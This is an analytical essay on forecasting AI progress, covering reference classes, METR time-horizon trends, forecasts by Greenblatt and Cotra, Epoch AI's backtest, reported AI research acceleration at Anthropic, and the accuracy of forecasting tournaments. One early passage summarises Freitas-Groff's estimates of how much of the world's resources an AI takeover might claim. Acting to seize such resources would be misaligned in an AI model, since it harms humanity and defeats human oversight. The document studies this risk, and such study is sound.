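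AI's effect on mathematics casts doubt on Davidson's assumption that each year of research has the same chance of success. If AI speeds up AI research as it has sped up mathematics, each later year will produce as much progress as many earlier ones. This doesn't show that 1/170 was the wrong first-trial probability for AGI, since Davidson used conjectures only as an example of hard intellectual goals. AI has given us no comparable reason to abandon base rates for railway costs, because people still build railways in much the same way.

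### Electricity, growth modes and a new species

Forecasters use different reference classes to predict the effects of advanced AI. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They accept that AI could change society as much as these did. But they expect the change to take decades, because companies have to turn new methods into useful products, and people have to adopt the products and reorganize their work around them.

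AI is most often compared with the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption of AI to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

The mathematical results of 2026 don't contradict this view. A proof is useful as soon as someone has checked it, and a failed attempt harms nobody, so mathematics had few of the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere. Rapid adoption in hospitals or power stations would be much stronger evidence against the comparison with electricity. One weakness of the comparison is that electricity could not redesign factories, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could aid its own adoption by writing the software, planning the reorganization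 and training the staff. The speed of adoption would then depend partly on AI's abilities and partly on laws and habits that it may not be able to change.

Hanson's growth modes group AI with farming and industry instead, which implies an economy that doubles within days or weeks. A third comparison is with the arrival of a much more intelligent species. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looks at what happened to other animals when humans spread, including the large mammals that died out soon after people reached their territory, and at how much of the world's land and living matter people now use.

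His estimates of the share of other species that such a newcomer drives to extinction over 50 years range from 0 to 67%. His estimates of the share of resources it takes over range from less than one part in ten billion to 50%. The low figures are partly due to adjustments for how exceptional humans are, since most new species, even capable ones, have no such effects.

Because the range is so wide, the average depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. For the same set of comparisons, Freitas-Groff's weighted arithmetic mean for the share of resources is 6%, while the geometric mean, which gives very small estimates much more influence, is 0.014%, more than 400 times lower.

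Freitas-Groff also compares AI with earlier inventions that seemed threatening. None of them has wiped out humanity, so the estimate depends on a starting belief, as in Laplace's rule. Under his starting belief, if *n* such inventions have not caused extinction, the chance that the next one will is 0.5/(*n* + 1). Seven earlier inventions would give 6%, and 80 would give 0.6%, which are close to the ends of his published range. Someone who counts nuclear weapons as one invention therefore gets a higher estimate than someone who counts each type of bomb separately.

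Other reference classes lead to different conclusions. Known threats such as asteroids and engineered diseases give at most a 0.06% chance of human extinction over 50 years. Governments and corporations are in some ways more capable than any single person. They control between 5% and 50% of resources on his various measures, and people have mostly survived them.

These comparisons are hard to combine because they concern different outcomes. Electricity is evidence about how quickly people adopt a tool, growth modes are evidence about output, and the spread of humans is evidence about what happens to those who are no longer the most capable. AI could still end up controlling most resources even if businesses adopt it slowly. Averaging the classes would hide their advocates' main disagreement, which is over whether AI will remain a tool.

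### The argument over the outside view

In 2008, Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias that past growth transitions offered an outside view of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk who also wrote for the blog at the time, replied that the outside view has a good record only when new cases come from the same process as old ones. For example, a student who always finishes essays the day before the deadline will probably do so again. Farming and industry had different causes, though they may look alike on a growth chart, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why a machine that could improve itself should follow their pattern.

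Hanson answered that everyone has to reason from some abstraction, and that abstractions already tested on many familiar cases deserve more trust than new ones devised for the case at hand. On this view, Yudkowsky's account of self-improving AI was the riskier choice because nobody had tested it.

In a later post, Yudkowsky complained that people were using the phrase "outside view" to end arguments. They would assign a case to a reference class and treat any discussion of causes as a bias. The other side could then choose a different class, leading to what critics call reference class tennis. For example, one side might compare AI with the industrial revolution, and the other with failed predictions of the end of the world.

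Freitas-Groff accepts that this happens but thinks it does limited damage. He argues that some reference classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of results is informative, and that listing the classes shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a very high or low probability. His own list, for example, implies that people who give more weight to what humans did to other animals should be more worried about AI, which clarifies the disagreement but doesn't help settle it.

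Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, proposed in 2021 that people stop using the phrase "outside view". By then people used it for reference classes, but also for extrapolating trends, making loose analogies, deferring to experts and distrusting claims that sound strange. He objected that people were giving these other methods credit for the good evidence behind reference classes. He suggested naming the specific method instead, so that others could ask how well it works.

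Mathematics in 2025 supports Kokotajlo's point. AI Impacts' base rate for conjectures was an outside view, and it implied that almost nothing would happen to the most famous problems in the following year. Extrapolating AI's progress from failing at long multiplication to winning Olympiad medals was also an outside view in the looser sense, and it suggested that AI would soon do much harder mathematics. Calling both methods "the outside view" would have hidden the choice between them, which mattered because their forecasts were so different.

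The case for starting from base rates comes mostly from forecasting tournaments. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that the most accurate forecasters usually begin with how often something happens and then adjust for the details. Asked whether a particular American family has a pet, they would first look up what share of American households have one. In a four-year tournament, an hour of training that covered this and other habits reduced forecasting errors by 6% to 11%. Most of the questions were about world politics over the next few months. Relevant base rates are often available for such questions, and the causes rarely change completely before the answer is known.

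### Rules for choosing a class

Yudkowsky's preference for cases with the same causes would have helped with some of the forecasts whose outcomes are now known. Demographers who believed that falling death rates would eventually lower birth rates were right to compare Asia with Europe. A forecaster who asked who was proving the theorems would have discarded the old rate for conjectures sooner. But experts on aging also thought they understood the causes of long life, and record life expectancy kept passing the limits they proposed. The rule works only if the forecaster knows which causes matter, and a forecaster who is wrong about them can't learn that from the rule.

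Hanson's preference for well-tested abstractions favors regression to the mean, which did well at forecasting China's growth. By the same standard, his own growth modes deserve little weight because they rest on so few transitions. The rule also fails when a well-tested process stops operating, as in 2026, when the curve for conjectures stopped holding after closely fitting centuries of mathematics.

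Using many reference classes, as Davidson and Freitas-Groff do, guards against relying on one bad comparison, but it helps less when all the classes share a flaw. Conjectures, scientific goals and past transformative technologies all reflect what human researchers achieved, so forecasts based on any of them would underestimate progress if AI took over much of the research. Adding more classes of this kind would narrow the range of estimates without making them more accurate.

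Starting from a base rate and adjusting works better in principle, because it leaves room for knowledge of the case. But the forecast then depends heavily on the size of the adjustment, as Kahneman and Tversky's correction formula shows. Suppose that in June 2026 an AI expert had expected 30 of the 100 most-discussed problems to be solved within six months, compared with the historical average of 0.3. If such experts' estimates had a correlation of 0.6 with the outcomes, the corrected forecast would be 18. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be about 3. Forecasters normally estimate that correlation from earlier predictions of the same kind, but hardly any existed in June 2026.

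## Where the current AI trend begins

Davidson's base rates barely moved while AI was improving fast, because they reflect only whether researchers have reached a goal. A trend in what AI can do changes with every new model. Forecasters most often use the trend in time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes its estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The estimates begin with models from 2019, so the record covers about seven years, and forecasters still disagree about how much of it to use.

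### From task times to a horizon

METR has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic test of success. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. An AI then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which we can write as:

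chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, *h* is the AI's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and *b* is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, the AI succeeds on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20% of tasks four times as long as its horizon.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. This refers to how long tasks take a person, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. GPT-5's chance of success varied among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

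The human times come from people new to the task, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new hire could do in two hours. METR also found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when scoring was based on the overall quality of the work instead of an automatic test.

Estimates for individual models are imprecise. METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom. That is about three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress if horizons double every seven months.

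The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR overestimates every task's length by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, METR may have hired stronger people for its harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

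### Seven months or four

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but the evidence for this came from only six models. With more models included, estimates based on data from 2023 or 2024 onward gave a doubling time of about four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figure, 3.6 months.

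The table shows what each doubling time implies if the horizon was 5 hours at the end of November 2025. It counts a month of work as 167 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon at end of 2026 | Horizon at end of 2027 | Reaches a month of work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 18 hours | 59 hours | November 2028 |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 48 hours | 380 hours | August 2027 |
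| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 61 hours | 620 hours | June 2027 |

The ratio between the four-month and seven-month forecasts doubles about every nine months. An error in the starting point matters less as time goes on. If the true horizon in November 2025 was 10 hours instead of 5, each date in the last column moves earlier by only one doubling time.

In the random walk model, a forecaster should drop the older data once the change in trend exceeds one standard error. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four raises the trend from 1.7 doublings a year to 3, a change of about 1.3. With two years of data after a break at the start of 2024 and five years before it, dropping the earlier models gives better forecasts unless yearly shocks are typically larger than 1.5 doublings, or a factor of nearly three. The models in METR's original study deviated from a steady doubling by less than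 that, so by early 2026 there was a good case for using only the recent data. The case is a little weaker because people picked the date of the break after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the change in trend.

Part of the speedup may come from the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, took much more improvement.

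The best models had horizons of a few minutes in 2023 and passed 30 minutes around the end of 2024, so they crossed this easy stretch around the time the fast trend seems to begin. Someone who starts the data window in 2023 may mistake a quirk of the tasks for faster progress. But horizons have kept doubling quickly since early 2025, when the best models were already past that stretch. Fithian found that difficulty beyond it rises about as METR assumes.

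### Greenblatt in August 2025

Few forecasters say which window they used, but two did so clearly enough to check the results. In August 2025, shortly after the release of GPT-5, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt compared doubling times of about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. He suspected that the fast pace of 2025 might reflect a single jump with OpenAI's o3 model in April, followed by ordinary progress. He therefore expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years, which would bring the horizon to two weeks of work around the start of 2028. It would reach that length in mid-2027 with a doubling time of 135 days, and in mid-2028 with one of 210 days.

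Six months after GPT-5, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Projecting forward from GPT-5's horizon gives 4.2 hours with a doubling time of 210 days, 4.8 hours with 170 days and 5.8 hours with 135 days. Only the last forecast, from the shortest window, falls inside the interval, and it is near the lower end. The comparison is rough because METR enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime. Still, the doubling time in the latest update is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is shorter than all three used above.

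Greenblatt had reason to be cautious about short-lived jumps. Earlier in 2025 he had found the arguments for very fast progress fairly convincing and thought horizons might reach 8 hours by August, but they reached just over 2 hours. After that, he cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. The events of 2026 make that look like a change in the wrong direction, though 2029 is still two years away.

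### Cotra in January 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, forecast AI time horizons for the end of that year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which implied somewhat under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours.

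A four-month doubling time would have given 48 hours. Cotra therefore gave less than a 20% chance to the result that the recent trend implied. She had adjusted for that trend, but had moved only about a fifth of the way from the long-run forecast to the forecast implied by the recent trend.

Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later. In March, Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She didn't put much weight on the exact estimate of a 12-hour time horizon, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours in METR's set at least once. Her new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Starting from 12 hours in early February, the seven-month trend gives 35 hours by then, the four-month trend 78 and the 3.6-month trend 96, so she was now predicting slightly faster growth than the fastest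 of these trends.

A forecaster who had used only the two latest models would have made a much higher forecast, about 600 hours by the end of 2026. The estimates for those models rose from 4.8 to 12 hours in two and a half months, a doubling every 1.9 months. But the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, so the real improvement could have been small. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," and concluded at the time that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

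METR can't score Cotra's forecast exactly. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Her median and most of her 20th-to-80th-percentile range lie above that limit. The evidence that 24 hours was too low comes from extrapolating the 3.6-month trend, which gives about 61 hours starting from Opus 4.5 and 96 starting from Opus 4.6.

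Both forecasters relied on the longer record, and both forecasts seem to have been too low. These errors are closer to one piece of evidence than two, because the forecasters used the same series and missed the same change within six months of each other. If progress had slowed after o3, as Greenblatt suspected it might, the longer record would have looked like the better basis for a forecast.

Cotra also gave a reason why the trend might steepen. A month-long project is fairly easy to split into smaller pieces, while several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage others and keep making progress on projects of any size, and the measured horizon would then rise sharply. She doubted this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough for workers who don't understand the whole might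 itself take two months. But if it works for many projects, forecasts that assume a constant doubling time will be too low, whichever period that doubling time is estimated from.

### Epoch AI's backtest

Time horizon is only one measure, and looking at a chart is a poor way to find a break in a trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared how well eight curves predicted the performance of later models on four measures.

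The first measure was METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale. The second was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. The third combined several mathematics tests. The fourth came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems for which an AI has five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

| Curve | Score at time *t* | What it means for progress |
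|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a new pace |
| Line with a possible break | One line or two, depending on the data | Constant pace, or one change |
| Logarithmic bend | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)<sup>*p*</sup>, with *p* above 1 | Acceleration that depends on *p* |
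| Exponential | *a* + *be*<sup>*ct*</sup> | Pace grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Infinite score at *t*₀ |

Reasoning models, which first appeared in late 2024, work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. Companies trained them with much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, and let them use more computation per question. These changes all came within a few months, so splitting the trend there doesn't show which one mattered.

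The backtest used expanding windows, with the earliest cutoffs in January 2024 for time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff.

On time horizon, the ECI and mathematics, separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single line did best, with no sign of acceleration. These conclusions held when Epoch AI prepared the data in four different ways, such as counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from three large companies.

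The choice between the successful curves matters a lot for the next few years, because the split implies a faster but constant pace from now on, while the hyperbola implies an infinite score at some date. Six-month forecasts are too short to distinguish them well. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the split on individual measures, and Epoch AI said it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. There were also few independent tests, since only three or four separate six-month periods fit between the earliest cutoffs and April 2026 on the three measures that accelerated.

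The split also benefited from hindsight. Nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models in early 2024, because none had come out. The curve with a break estimated from the data is closer to what a forecaster could have used at the time, but detecting a break this way requires data from several models released after it. The backtest is good evidence that progress sped up, but it makes the speedup look easier to detect than it was.

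The WeirdML result has two plausible explanations. Acceleration may be limited to tasks that are easy to check, since companies have trained models heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and much less on work with WeirdML's restrictions. Or the WeirdML record may be too short, since it includes only about a year of models from before the split. The first explanation matters more for forecasts of transformative AI, because most work in the economy has no automatic test of success.

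### A second break at Anthropic

In November 2026, evidence from inside Anthropic suggested another break. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), investigators with access to internal data estimated that the company's progress was about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times and that the main public measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. METR thought that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the speedup.

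Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and wrote that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to interpret the removed evidence.

The size of the speedup depends on the earlier period used for comparison. Mowshowitz uses March 2024 to October 2025, while *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses the twelve months before October 2025. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, during both periods. If its pace doubled then, as Epoch AI's results suggest it might have, the average over the 19 months from March 2024 would be about 1.4 times the original pace, and twice that average would be 2.8 times the original pace. That would be a speedup of only 1.4 over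 the pace just before October 2025. With the twelve-month baseline, the speedup over that same pace would be about 1.7.

A one-time jump can also look like a faster trend. A lab that usually gains 15 points a year on an index might gain an extra 15 at once when it introduces a much larger model. Its progress would double that year, then return to 15 points the next. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise didn't change, but that the internal models make this hard to defend.

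The blogger nostalgebraist replied that each lab had one break in its trend, at a different time. If so, combining the labs could be misleading. Suppose three labs each switch once from a seven-month doubling time to a four-month one, at six-month intervals. Their average growth rate rises in three steps over a year, so an accelerating curve will fit the combined trend well even though each lab sped up only once. Garfinkel made a similar point about the spread of industry from country to country. A forecaster who accepts nostalgebraist's reading should extrapolate each lab's new pace as a straight line. A second speedup within the same lab would be evidence against this reading. The published comparison can't rule out a second speedup at Anthropic, because its baseline mixes the periods before and after reasoning models.

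Cotra checked whether a doubling in the pace of AI progress was plausible by asking how much faster researchers would have to work. AI progress comes from more computing and from better methods. If computing grows at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. When methods account for half of normal progress, doubling the total requires them to improve three times as fast, and when they account for two-thirds, two and a half times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by roughly the square of the speedup in methods. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra put this at four to nine times, then raised it to about ten because good ideas get harder to find.

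Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about twelve times. This is surprisingly close to the calculated speedup, but it is weak support, because people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them and the calculation could easily have given five or twenty.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Later that month, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss over time. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated from this record that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Based on standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing and data, people would have expected a slowdown.

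Loss has an advantage over time horizon for finding a break in the trend, because measuring it doesn't require human task times or a supply of ever harder tasks. But it is less directly related to what forecasters want to know, since nobody can reliably predict how much a given fall in loss will lengthen time horizons or speed up research.

One reply to METR's calculation is that OpenAI's pretraining fell behind in earlier years and then caught up when delayed work arrived all at once. If so, both periods are unusual, and the best estimate comes from a window that contains both. Four years at the old rate plus ten months at seven times that rate add up to just under ten years of progress at the old rate in a little under five years, an average of about twice the old rate. A forecaster who believes the whole speedup was catching up should therefore expect loss to fall about twice as fast as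 it did before 2026, rather than seven times as fast.

The two readings will soon lead to very different predictions. Continued fast progress through 2027 would be strong evidence against the second reading, because a backlog runs out. OpenAI trains only a few large models in a window as short as ten months.

### Tasks inside the companies

Another objection is that forecasters are extrapolating the wrong series. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released about their employees' work. He converted ECI scores into time horizons and estimated that the best models in September 2026 could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. When he compared the same models in both sets of data, the gaps fell to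 33-fold and 41-fold.

This is strong evidence that a long benchmark horizon doesn't mean an AI can reliably do office tasks of that length. It fits METR's own finding that agents do worse on messy work. But an 80% threshold is demanding for real tasks. If one in ten requests is impossible as stated, an AI has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach it.

Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. The company's results for longer tasks suggest faster growth. OpenAI reported that its agents completed an estimated 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The odds of success rose from 0.30 to 0.85, or 2.9-fold. On METR's curve with *b* equal to 1, the horizon grows by the same factor as the odds, so it would have doubled about every four and a half months. A flatter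 curve would imply a shorter doubling time.

The internal data show a much lower level than METR's tasks, but not clearly a slower trend. Someone who wants to know when AI will take over a job should start from the lower level. A 33-fold gap means a delay of about 20 months if the doubling time is four months, and about three years if it is seven.

### The AI Futures Project changes its forecast

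The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. On 10 November 2026 the group moved its forecasts much earlier, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the report to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times faster than its historical pace. Less than three months earlier, even the group's fastest model-based forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

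Kokotajlo's group focused on when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. AI roughly meets this standard when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Everyone in the group now thought it would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

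| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in research judgment continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported speedup of staff keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Speedup per ECI point keeps increasing | July or December 2027 |
| Group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

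The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Most extrapolate from roughly the last year, and several rely on Anthropic's data, so if that year was unusual, they would share the same error. If the true overall speedup at Anthropic was 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, it would have surprised few people. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

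Adding a little more history can also change the full model's forecast substantially. The model simulates many possible paths of AI progress, and the forecast of February 2027 comes from keeping only the paths that match METR's estimate for November 2026. Many of those paths were already accelerating very steeply. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speedup of about 1.2 in May 2026, the steepest paths no longer fit, and the forecast moved later.

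## How surveys and tournaments have scored on AI

Greenblatt and Cotra explained their forecasts unusually clearly, but they are only two people. Tournaments and surveys have collected AI forecasts from hundreds of people at a time, and some of those forecasts can now be scored because their target dates have passed.

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The participants were 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-range questions in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other subjects. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning.

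By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved. MATH contains mathematics contest problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
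|---|---:|---:|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Domain experts gave these four results between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. Better language models produced all four, so anyone who underestimated language models would have missed all of them. The results therefore favor the experts by perhaps only a few to one, much less than the ratio of about 65 to 1 they would give if the outcomes were independent.

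Both groups expected too much change in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

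The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The institute also reports in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the two groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

Individual participants did not beat two very simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change method, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both methods, but assuming no change would have predicted AI benchmarks very poorly.

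### What the tournament's forecasters relied on

Each team wrote a summary of its arguments. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes one in which the team attributes its disagreement about advanced AI to the choice of data window. Some members projected from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while others took "the long view", pointing out that the idea of AI had been around for about 75 years and that many predictions over that time had been too optimistic. Other teams also gave weight to the record of failed predictions, including Kurzweil's.

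Some of the low forecasts came from looking at only a few years of data rather than a long history. Several teams noticed that the most expensive training runs had cost roughly $10 million for a few years, and inferred that spending had leveled off. One team calculated that if an earlier trend had continued, the largest run of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, while GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. The team took the shortfall as a sign that the trend had ended.

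On another question, the teams forecast how efficiently AI could learn to classify images, compared with a 2012 system called AlexNet. They had a past trend to work from and expected it to slow. The trend was the 44-fold saving in computing that Davidson had also used, or about 1.7-fold a year. Extending that pace gives a 382-fold saving by the end of 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030. One team objected that such high rates "usually revert to the mean". Regression to the mean requires a class of comparable cases with a known average, and the team's summary didn't name one, so its argument only resembled the outside view. UN demographers made a similar mistake when they expected fertility to return to replacement level.

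*XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar 2023) compares the tournament's forecasts with the inputs to Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a model of when transformative AI will arrive. In Epoch AI's default inputs, which extend past trends, spending on the largest training run grows by 34% to 91% a year. Superforecasters forecast growth of 6% to 11%, and experts 6% to 20%. Epoch AI also relied on an estimate that algorithms for computer vision had improved about 2.5-fold a year, while superforecasters expected 1.2- to 1.6-fold and experts 1.4- to 1.7-fold. Putting the superforecasters' figures into the model moved its median date from 2036 to 2065.

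Some of this gap comes from the length of the forecast. Hadshar calculated the tournament's spending growth from forecasts for 2024 and 2050, so it is a 26-year average. Starting from $60 million, 34% annual growth would bring spending on the largest run to about $120 billion by 2050, and 91% would bring it to more than ten times the world's current yearly output. Growth at the top of Epoch AI's range therefore has to slow well before 2050, so a forecaster could accept the recent trend and still give a much lower average.

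The superforecasters' short-run forecasts were also too low. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest training run of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 had cost about $50 million by August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known this at the time. Epoch AI also had research on spending and algorithms that came out after October 2022, so part of its advantage was better data.

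### Steinhardt's contest

A smaller contest had already produced some warnings. In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group commissioned forecasts from professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind. The forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of the end of each June from 2022 to 2025, giving probability distributions instead of single numbers. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool.

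Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the best score on MATH was 6.9% when the forecasting contest began. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the score reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. AI also improved a little faster than expected at recognizing actions in videos, but more slowly than expected at recognizing images altered to fool it.

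The MATH result came from Google's Minerva model and appeared on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the best score had been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Progress on a single benchmark can come in jumps like this, so a forecaster's score for one date depends partly on luck. Still, the jump was larger than the forecasters had thought plausible even over several years. They had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had been surprised by their optimism.

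Hypermind's software limited how wide some distributions could be, which may have made the MMLU forecast look more overconfident than it was. To check whether better forecasters would do better, Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, for a forecast of MATH in 2026. The 2022 MATH score was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's distribution for 2026.

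A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested that the forecasters could have used as a reference class how quickly AI improves on other benchmarks after researchers introduce them. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. One case chosen in hindsight proves little, but a collection of such cases would have given the forecasters a good reason to widen their ranges. They could not have got that reason from a straight line through the early MATH scores, because so few systems had attempted the test.

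Steinhardt then entered his own forecasts for June 2023. For MATH, he listed specific ways AI might improve, such as training on more mathematics and better prompting, and estimated how many points each could add. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, and the actual gain was about 19. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result of 86.4% at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, did slightly better.

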